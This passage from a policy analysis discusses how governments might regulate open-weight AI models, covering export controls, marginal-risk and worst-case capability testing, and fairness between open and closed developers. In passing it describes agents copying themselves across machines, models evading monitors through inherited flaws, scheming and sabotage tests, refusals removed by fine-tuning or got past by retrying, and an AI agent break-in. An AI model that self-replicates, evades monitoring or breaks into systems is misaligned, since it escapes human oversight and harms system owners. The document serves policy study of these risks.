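Finding that person is a job for the police. In September 2026, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, urged the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply, and to do so before criminals routinely use these models. Most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, according to the paper. Its examples come from reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can monitor their own customers, so the pattern may partly reflect how much easier it is to detect misuse of closed models. Investigators can ask the company hosting a model for an account's records, but if a suspect runs a private copy, they have to identify the suspect first, and any records are on the suspect's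 own machine.

### Suppliers of computing power

Anyone who needs many processors will probably rent them, which gives the supplier some information about large projects. During the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department proposed reporting requirements for leading AI developers and cloud providers, as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described at the time, but the requirements never took effect.

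A rule that made suppliers report customers using more than a million processor-hours would probably have caught Beam, which used 7 million. The threshold would have to be about a hundred times lower to catch DeepSWE, and it would then also catch many ordinary businesses. A supplier can see how many processors a customer is using, but it may not know whether they are training an agent or a translation program. It would not see someone removing a model's refusals on a laptop.

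*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still favors regulating hardware. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as files, and contrasts them with uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. Computer chips are physical too, so governments could verify controls on them. Since a government might use such controls for censorship, the paper proposes that several countries should have to agree before anyone activates one, and that the powers should expire unless renewed. It also proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harm.

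### Export controls

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after release, but only at the right chokepoints. It opens with a case involving closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

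The order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself. The next day Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on use, and promoted the model as available without borders, Lawfare reports. Once the weights were public, Commerce could not have shut off access to that model.

Hosting is a possible chokepoint for open-weight models too, but the law is unsettled. The Commerce Department claims that providing access to a model counts as exporting it, which the legal site Mondaq calls a novel position in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that officials and companies are struggling to define an export when a model stays in the United States and people elsewhere use it through the cloud. Even if the department's reading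 stands, a host outside the United States could keep serving an open-weight model.

Controls on weights have mostly excluded open models. The Biden administration's framework for AI exports covered only closed models, according to the law and policy site Just Security, which expects controls on open ones to be porous and ineffective. Anthropic's proposals for open-weight models therefore focus on earlier stages of development. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the company wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but not a ban on open weights. Chip controls could slow the training of future models but would not affect copies of existing ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that miss their aims while imposing serious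 costs.

Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, which could restrict their publication. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover them. By October it had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. A restriction on publishing would be effective for new models, but it would apply to developers at release, as a capability threshold does.

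### What a ban could reach

A safety review needs some consequence for a model that fails. Tech Policy Press argues that this must include a ban on dangerous open-weight models, though it notes that many people think such a ban would be impossible to enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

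Under a US ban, separate rules could punish American companies for publishing the weights, order American sites to remove them, and forbid American hosts and businesses to run them. The government could do little about a foreign developer or an American with a copy on a hard drive. Other governments would also have reasons not to cooperate. Two days after the order to Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

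### Which rules need a capability test

Suppose the company in the earlier coding example publishes its model's weights, and a bank runs the model with the ten-step pause. A regulator can require the bank to keep the pause, check its logs and fine it for removing the limit. The regulator cannot hold the developer to a ten-step limit on copies that other people run, and it will probably never hear about a hobbyist who deletes the pause at home. It can therefore base its rules for the bank on the deployed configuration, even though the model is open, but its rules for the developer have to address capability before release, because the developer can do little afterwards. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is hard once the weights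 are public.

How far a government can rely on rules for operators depends on how much damage one private copy of a model could do. If serious harm would take a large organisation running thousands of agents, regulators could probably find most of the operators capable of it. If one person with a gaming computer could cause it, regulators would need to stop the release of the weights.

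## Does worst-case testing overlook models that are already available?

A worst-case test estimates the most that outsiders could get out of one model, without accounting for what they can already get from others. If a downloadable model can already do ten-hour jobs, blocking a new one that can only do nine-hour jobs protects hardly anyone. According to the marginal-risk objection, a release matters only for the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

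Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the objection in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), written while the US Commerce Department was preparing a report on open weights for the President. In that report, published in July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration also judged open weights by their marginal risk and advised against restricting them for the time being.

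Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing each kind of misuse. An assessor identifies the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of any risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies against these steps and found that only one completed them all. They add that the other six are not necessarily wrong, but do not show on their own that open models increase the risk.

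In their own assessments, they found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone. They found little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For this second finding, they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

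An October 2026 result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tests that assumption. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, so attackers may not have gained an overall advantage, but a finding of low marginal risk should clearly state when it was made.

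### Comparing two worst cases

The objection changes what testers compare a model with, but they still have to measure its worst-case capability. Let W_new be the worst-case time horizon of the new model, W_old that of the best open model already available, T a fixed threshold, and d the increase that a rule-maker will tolerate. A fixed rule requires

W_new ≤ T

and a marginal rule requires

W_new ≤ W_old + d

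Both rules use W_new, the new model's worst-case score, and the marginal rule also needs the old model's worst-case score. Suppose the old model scores 3 hours as released and the new one 3.2 hours, so the release seems to add almost nothing. The old model has already had a lot of agentic training, and fine-tuning raises it only to 3.6 hours. The new one has had little, and the same fine-tuning budget raises it to 6.4 hours. The release then adds 2.8 hours. Testers who fine-tune only the new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, overstate the addition because they compare its fine-tuned score with the old model's score as released.

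The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with existing technology, with a closed model behind an API, or with a hypothetical alternative. Closed models have consistently been more capable than open ones, so every open release would pass a comparison with them on ability alone. However, the host of a closed model also puts controls on its use. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these controls make the model safe, since people get round them too. A fair comparison therefore has to include how well the controls work.

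### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a marginal test of Inkling, the open-weight model the company released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the two models would make existing harmful abilities easier to use, for example because they handle images and sound and are easy to customise.

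Its own tests covered weapons-related science and hacking, other kinds of misuse (including by agents with tools), and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. On all of them the two models performed much like other open-weight models. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
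- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal), sabotage, and the ability to recognise a test.

Thinking Machines says the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. It says that where they tested safeguards, they found them not meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The finding about safeguards matters little for an open release, since the company accepts that outsiders can remove refusals.

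Thinking Machines therefore also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, though it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

The evidence is weaker for autonomy. The company reports results for the fine-tuned versions only on weapons and hacking tasks, which do not show how a modified Inkling would behave in Apollo's tests. The training it describes also made the models compliant but did not teach them to do longer tasks. Someone who wanted a more autonomous Inkling would probably also train it on long programming tasks, much as OpenAI trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. The tests support the company's conclusion about weapons and hacking,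 but Inkling's worst-case time horizon remains unknown.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the argument about marginal risk depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

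In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison limited to hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and also tested it on simulated networks. The table gives the age of the closed models that the best open model matched in each test.

| Test | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
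|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, average for early 2026 | Various | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, September 2026 | Various | About 7 months |

The simulated networks come closest to measuring autonomy. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an agent to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The networks have no active defenders, so even a complete run would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

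DeepSeek V4-Pro did relatively worse on the long test, "The Last Ones", than on the short tasks. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks, but on the long test it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model when Anthropic released it. Open models may therefore be further behind on long autonomous work than on short problems, although AISI considers the test networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. An autonomy threshold would depend mainly on the ability to keep a long plan going.

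AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. It also did no fine-tuning, so these gaps are between released versions. The gap between worst cases could be larger or smaller.

The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. But GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier, before two closed models made unusually large jumps in April. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed US models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2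 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at attacking software.

Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure hides which abilities the open models have and which they lack. A regulator who cares about autonomy should therefore not use the four-month figure from a general index.

If time horizons double every six months and the best open model is four to seven months behind the best closed one, the closed model's time horizon is about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. When the best closed model reaches eight hours, the best open one is at about 3.6 to 5 hours, and it reaches eight hours four to seven months later. On these assumptions, the lag gives a regulator some warning but does not keep open models below the threshold.

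### How small steps add up

A marginal test compares each release with the last, so its baseline rises as models improve. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models as "based on a moving target" and tied to the company's internal frameworks. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

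Suppose a rule permits any release whose worst-case horizon is at most 25% above that of the best open model available, and that model's horizon is 3 hours. Five developers could then publish, one after another, models with horizons of about 3.75, 4.7, 5.9, 7.3 and 9.2 hours. Every release would pass, though a fixed eight-hour threshold would have blocked the fifth. If the releases came two months apart, the fifth would appear ten months after the 3-hour model.

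A rule-maker could stop this by freezing the baseline, so that every model has to stay within, say, twice the horizon of the best open model on a chosen date. But with a 3-hour baseline, that rule is just a fixed threshold of 6 hours.

The marginal objection is stronger once an open model has crossed the threshold. If a sixth developer wants to publish a nine-hour model, a fixed threshold forbids it, although anyone can already download one that reaches 9.2 hours. The ban would heavily burden that developer and protect almost nobody. A rule could apply the fixed threshold only until an open model crosses it, then switch to a marginal test. However, one release from a country without the rule would then lift the limit everywhere. Supporters of the marginal view would accept that, since the ability would already be public. Others would object that it gives every government a reason to wait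 for another country's developer to go first.

A release that adds no new ability can still add risk by making an existing ability cheaper to use. At the prices AISI lists, a full-length run on one of its networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker, but somebody could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A marginal test that compares only time horizons would not detect this added risk.

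Tse and colleagues combine their worst-case test with a marginal one, in which they compare a release with the most capable closed models to decide how much further scrutiny it needs. A release that exceeds those models needs the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring. One at about the same level needs standardised evaluations, and one well below it needs only simplified testing and industry self-governance.

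Under this system, a given level of ability gets less scrutiny each year. If horizons double every six months, an eight-hour model that matches the frontier today will be well below it in a year, when the best closed models reach 32 hours. Lighter scrutiny makes sense only if defences have improved enough by then to cope with unmonitored eight-hour agents. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

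### Is the danger at the closed frontier?

The marginal argument can also be a reason to doubt that open models need an autonomy threshold at all. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover, which they call speculative. If people are just as likely to lose control of a closed model, a special test for open models would target a risk that openness doesn't increase.

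The lack of evidence should be read with care, because developers cannot see how people use downloaded models. Tse and colleagues also classify some closely related problems as accidents. These include otherwise harmless fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model, such as an ability to game monitoring, that spreads to many products. When an agent evades its monitors because of an inherited flaw, the accident is hard to distinguish from a loss of control.

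danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Tse and colleagues. The author, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the main danger is recursive self-improvement that goes on until nobody can contain the resulting AI. Current open models, the post argues, are neither intelligent enough nor able to run long enough to do this. Smaller laboratories could not use them for it either, because the research needs enormous computing power. The remedy is to stop development at the frontier, which does not require a ban on open weights.

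Some recent evidence supports the claim that closed developers are pulling ahead. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes a METR study which concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics object that Anthropic redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. In any case, public comparisons of released models cannot show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

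Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a related argument that if companies learned to align their closed models, so that they reliably pursued the goals people intend, a lead of about six months over open models would let the closed models warn people about dangerous open ones and help prepare defences. The essay is neutral on open weights and treats criminal misuse as the more troubling problem. Its argument depends on companies solving alignment first, which it acknowledges nobody yet knows how to do.

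These are good reasons to watch the closed frontier first, but weaker reasons not to test open models. The claim that open models cannot run long enough is about worst-case autonomy, so only a test that includes better scaffolds and fine-tuning can support it. The need for computing power makes self-improvement less likely, but it matters much less for an agent that copies itself to other people's machines, as a 27-billion-parameter model did in Palisade's laboratory.

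If closed developers at the frontier paused and open ones continued at their present pace, the open models would catch up in four to seven months and become the frontier. A pause would therefore eventually have to cover open models too.

The Sanders–Casar bill, which danielms mentions as a possible way to stop frontier development, would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24, which is below that threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months before it, scored 150. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much computing. An open-weight developer could therefore come close to a paused frontier without being subject to the pause.

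### Agents that criminals direct

Neither argument says much about a person who deliberately uses an autonomous agent to do harm, and there open release plainly matters. Suppose someone wants an agent to break into a series of company networks overnight. Let a be the chance that the agent would succeed if nobody interfered, and c the chance that the company hosting the model notices and stops it. The chance that the attack succeeds is

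a × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical example, a closed model's attacks might succeed 60% of the time without intervention, but its host stops 80% of them, so only 12% succeed. A weaker open model's attacks succeed 30% of the time, and nobody stops them because the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Attacks with the weaker model therefore succeed 2.5 times as often. If the host stopped only half the attacks, the two success rates would be equal, and if it stopped fewer, the closed model's attacks would succeed more often.

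Nobody has published a reliable figure for c. It may be low because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, searching for software flaws is also ordinary security work, so a host has to guess which customers mean harm. For open models, c is close to zero unless the attacker rents them from a vigilant host. The safeguards trained into the weights add little. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI develop software attacks without resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again.

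Autonomy makes the difference larger. A person who uses a model only for advice still has to do the break-in and can be caught doing it. An agent that carries out the whole attack lets one person run many attacks at once.

Open-weight models also weaken the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Suppose an attacker tells an agent to keep spreading from machine to machine. If the agent relies on a closed model, every copy has to send requests to the company that hosts the model, and the company can stop them all by closing the accounts. To escape this, the agent would have to steal the model's weights, which the developer guards. An agent built on an open model can download the weights from Hugging Face. Each copy can then run on its own, and even the attacker may be unable to recall it.

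Open release therefore removes an obstacle from at least one route to loss of control. The evidence that an agent could take this route is still limited to laboratory machines with easy flaws, so Tse and colleagues can fairly say it is not substantial. But a careless or malicious person could bring about this scenario without a scheming model, if the agent could break into machines, find suitable hardware and stay undetected. Apollo tested Inkling for scheming and sabotage, whereas a worst-case test of this danger would put a fine-tuned copy on a network and measure how far it spread.

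## Is the worst-case standard unfair to open developers?

Under a worst-case standard, a regulator judges an open-weight model by what a well-funded outsider could turn it into. Open developers can object that this is unfair if the same regulator judges closed models by how their developers normally run them.

### The complaint

Closed models can escape their developers' limits too. Customers get round safeguards with jailbreak prompts, which CBS News describes as common and relatively easy. Customers of a fine-tuning service can remove a model's safeguards through training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Thieves can copy private weights. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that closed developers were investing vast resources to prevent this, which suggests they saw theft as a real risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company can lose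 control of a model whose weights it never published. If someone steals and publishes a closed model's weights, its developer is in the same position as an open developer, but without having prepared for the release.

The best-known version of the complaint is an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia published with 24 other signatories on July 24, 2026. The count reached 77 three days later (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*) and 235 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading US models at a much lower price (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The Trump administration was considering action against open models at the time.

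The signatories accept that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models also "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open release brings outside scrutiny, stronger defence and more competition.

There is good evidence that open weights help outsiders scrutinize models. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. The experiments on tampering and data filtering also required weights that researchers could modify.

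The evidence on whether open models help defenders is mixed. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the guardrails on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. But in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

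One worry is that a rule stopping open releases but not hosted products would remove some of the closed companies' cheapest rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this possible regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules would entrench the largest companies.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He also wrote that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies but would not hinder criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that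 it helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

Both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Both sides also support testing. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

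They differ on when to act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while a test before release concerns harms that have not happened yet. Waiting is more reasonable for a hosted product, because the developer can still change or withdraw it once the harm appears. This is a good reason to test open models early, though it doesn't justify testing closed models less.

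### One capability test, different deductions

A fair rule would assess the danger of the weights separately from the developer's safeguards. Testers would run the same worst-case test, with the same fine-tuning, on open and closed models. The developer would then get credit only for safeguards it could show would last under its planned release. This follows the two-step structure of the company frameworks.

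The capability test alone would not favour closed models. In July the US and UK institutes evaluated Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve attacking hardened software. The most severe outcome is running arbitrary code on the target, which Kimi never did. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By that measure the closed weights were far more dangerous, and the case for releasing those models rested on their safeguards.

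Closed developers can also misjudge their own models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has written that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, as reported in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

The deductions can be written as a formula. Let c be the chance that the host stops an attempt at misuse, as in the earlier comparison of attacks, and v the chance that someone steals and publishes the weights during the period the rule covers. The share of the uncontrolled risk that remains is

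r = v + (1 − v)(1 − c)

The developer of an open-weight model can stop almost no misuse (c is close to zero), so almost all of the risk remains (r is close to 1), whatever the risk of theft (v). Suppose a closed developer has a 3% risk of theft and stops 90% of misuse. About 13% of the risk then remains. If another closed developer has the same risk of theft but stops only 40% of misuse, about 61% remains. A regulator that allowed at most a fifth of the risk to remain would pass the first developer and reject the second, although both keep their weights private.

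Both numbers are hard to obtain. Independent testers could estimate c by trying to get harmful jobs past the host's controls, but v depends on rare events, so an auditor would have to infer it from the company's security. The formula may also overstate the harm from theft. A government that stole a model would probably keep it private, which would limit the harm to what that government did with it.

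How much a closed developer's restrictions should lower its worst-case autonomy score depends more on what customers can change than on whether they can download the weights. In the earlier example, a company's code editor pauses its agent after ten steps. If the company sells only the editor, customers cannot easily remove the pause, so it should count. If it also sells access to the model through an API, customers can write their own scaffold, so the pause should not count. If it sells fine-tuning as well, customers can try to train away the model's habit of asking permission. The company could still monitor and close accounts, but its model's worst-case time horizon would be nearly the same as if it had published the weights.

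China's draft export controls would cover the weights of advanced models but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The thresholds include two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A Chinese company could then sell foreigners the use of a model but would need approval to give them its weights, and nobody would have to test whether the controls on its hosted model worked. The government promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

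The White House reportedly plans to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. That trigger is closer to the equal test because it depends on what the model can do.

### Counting the same risk twice

Tse and colleagues ask assessors to measure the worst case for an open-weight model and also to apply a lower threshold to it. If both adjustments account for fine-tuning, they count it against the developer twice.

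The earlier model scores 3 hours as released and 6.75 hours with a better scaffold and fine-tuning, which is 2.25 times as long. With an eight-hour threshold, a regulator can compare 6.75 hours with 8. It can also test the model as released, divide the threshold by 2.25, and compare 3 hours with about 3.6. The model passes either way. If the regulator makes both adjustments and compares 6.75 hours with 3.6, the model fails. To pass, it would have to score no more than about 1.6 hours as released, a fifth of the legal threshold.

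Tse and colleagues justify the lower threshold by less supervised use and wider access. They apply it to the model's capability as released, so it could be mistaken for a shortcut for the worst-case measurement. That measurement already partly covers wider access, because they describe the wider group as people who can modify the model. The number of people who would try to cause harm is a separate reason that can justify a lower threshold.

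To see how much lower, let n be the number of people with access who would attempt something harmful, and suppose that each attempt's chance of success rises with the k-th power of the model's time horizon. Keeping the expected number of successes the same for both kinds of model requires

T_open / T_closed = (n_closed / n_open)^(1/k)

where T is the threshold for each. If an open release reaches ten times as many such people and k is 4, the eight-hour threshold falls to about 4.5 hours. If k is 2, it falls to about 2.5 hours. Nobody has measured k, so a rule-maker who lowered the threshold would be guessing at the size of the cut.

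Open release doesn't necessarily reach more people than hosting does. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, but one download can serve a whole company, and automated systems may account for others. Few individuals could run the model at home because it has 753 billion parameters, whereas anyone with an account can use a popular hosted chatbot. A small model that runs on a laptop reaches far more people without supervision. The threshold should therefore depend on how many people have access and whether anyone checks who they are. A hosted model that accepts anonymous customers would get a threshold no higher than an open model's, and a model available only to vetted users would get a higher one.

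Monitoring can also be counted twice. If a closed model already has a deduction because its host catches misuse, a regulator should not also lower the open model's threshold for lack of monitoring. Each difference should count once, with modification in the measured score, monitoring in the deductions, and the number of people with access in the threshold.

The allowance for scaffolds that appear after release is a justified difference in treatment, because a closed developer can retest its model next year and tighten the limits if the score has risen.

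### Who pays for the tests

To find out what an adversary could do with a given budget, a tester has to spend the same amount. The earlier example capped that budget at $1 million of computing or a quarter of the computing used to train the model, whichever was less. Under the same assumptions about price and training data, the burden is heaviest for small models as a share of training compute.

| Model | Computing to train it | Computing for the worst-case test | Test as a share of training |
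|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $375,000 | $94,000 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B (estimated) | $12 million | $1 million | 8% |
| A model at Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 operations | $2.1 billion | $1 million | 0.05% |

These figures leave out staff, and a small laboratory may have more trouble finding staff than processors. A university group could not easily repeat what Thinking Machines did to test Inkling.

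Most small developers should never need to run worst-case tests, because a quick test of the released version would show that their models fall far short of eight hours of autonomy. Tse and colleagues restrict their framework to models near the frontier so that it does not burden the rest of the open ecosystem. Amodei likewise welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

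Any exemption should depend on the model's measured score, because a small company can publish a highly capable model by starting from someone else's. For example, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to further training of that base. In Z.AI's own tests, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench and from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where agents had up to ten hours per task. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a start-up with enough money and a similar training recipe could have made the same improvement. Z.AI has not given the cost of the extra training, so it is unclear whether the adversary budget in a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have covered it.

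A model's distance from the threshold is a better basis for exemption than its distance from the frontier, because a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any less capable.

Governments could also pay part of the cost, as they already do when the US and UK institutes test open models. The industry letter's signatories ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. These would help small developers most if they included a ready-made set of long tasks and a standard fine-tuning recipe.

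A common rule would also help careful open developers compete with careless ones. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Under voluntary standards, the company that tests and holds back loses customers to the one that doesn't. A national law would fix this only among the companies it covers, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

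### Staged release, hosted fine-tuning and vetted access

A developer whose model fails the test for open release can still give people some access to it, but each of the main alternatives lacks something that a download would provide.

| Route | What users lose compared with a download | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Time, until the weights come out | Correct faults for everyone during the early stages |
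| Hosted fine-tuning | Offline use, full privacy, and certainty that access will continue | Inspect training jobs, monitor use, close accounts |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Use without permission; people who are not approved get nothing | Choose the users and remove them |
| Download for approved users only | Freedom to share the model | Little, once a copy leaks |

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of staged release. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI restricted the features most useful for attacks to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory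 had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. A two-week head start helps their maintainers if they can fix the flaws in that time. It helps much less with flaws that nobody has found yet, because the model can still find them after release. The head start also did not stop Epoch AI's researchers from using GLM-5.3 in October to build attacks on Firefox from published fixes.

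OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but the Firefox result gives his warning some support.

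Because Z.AI gave an approximate date in advance, outsiders had reason to see the delay as preparation for a release it had already decided on. Thinking Machines describes a stricter version, in which a developer moves to the next stage only if the evidence supports it and may never release the weights. The company has not yet settled what evidence would justify each step or what should stop the process.

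Staged release could make a worst-case estimate of autonomy more accurate. While a model is available only through an API, outsiders build scaffolds for it, and the developer can see how long their agents run and which ones succeed. Before publishing the weights, the developer can test the model with the best of these scaffolds. It learns about the effects of fine-tuning this way only if it also offers fine-tuning as a service.

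Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness, since customers can use their own data and training methods while the provider can still revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the claim. It accepts that fine-tuning creates more potential for misuse than ordinary API access. The host could limit this by measuring the time horizon of each customer's finished model, which no developer can do with downloaded copies. With hosting, though, a customer like Revolut would lose its independence from the supplier.

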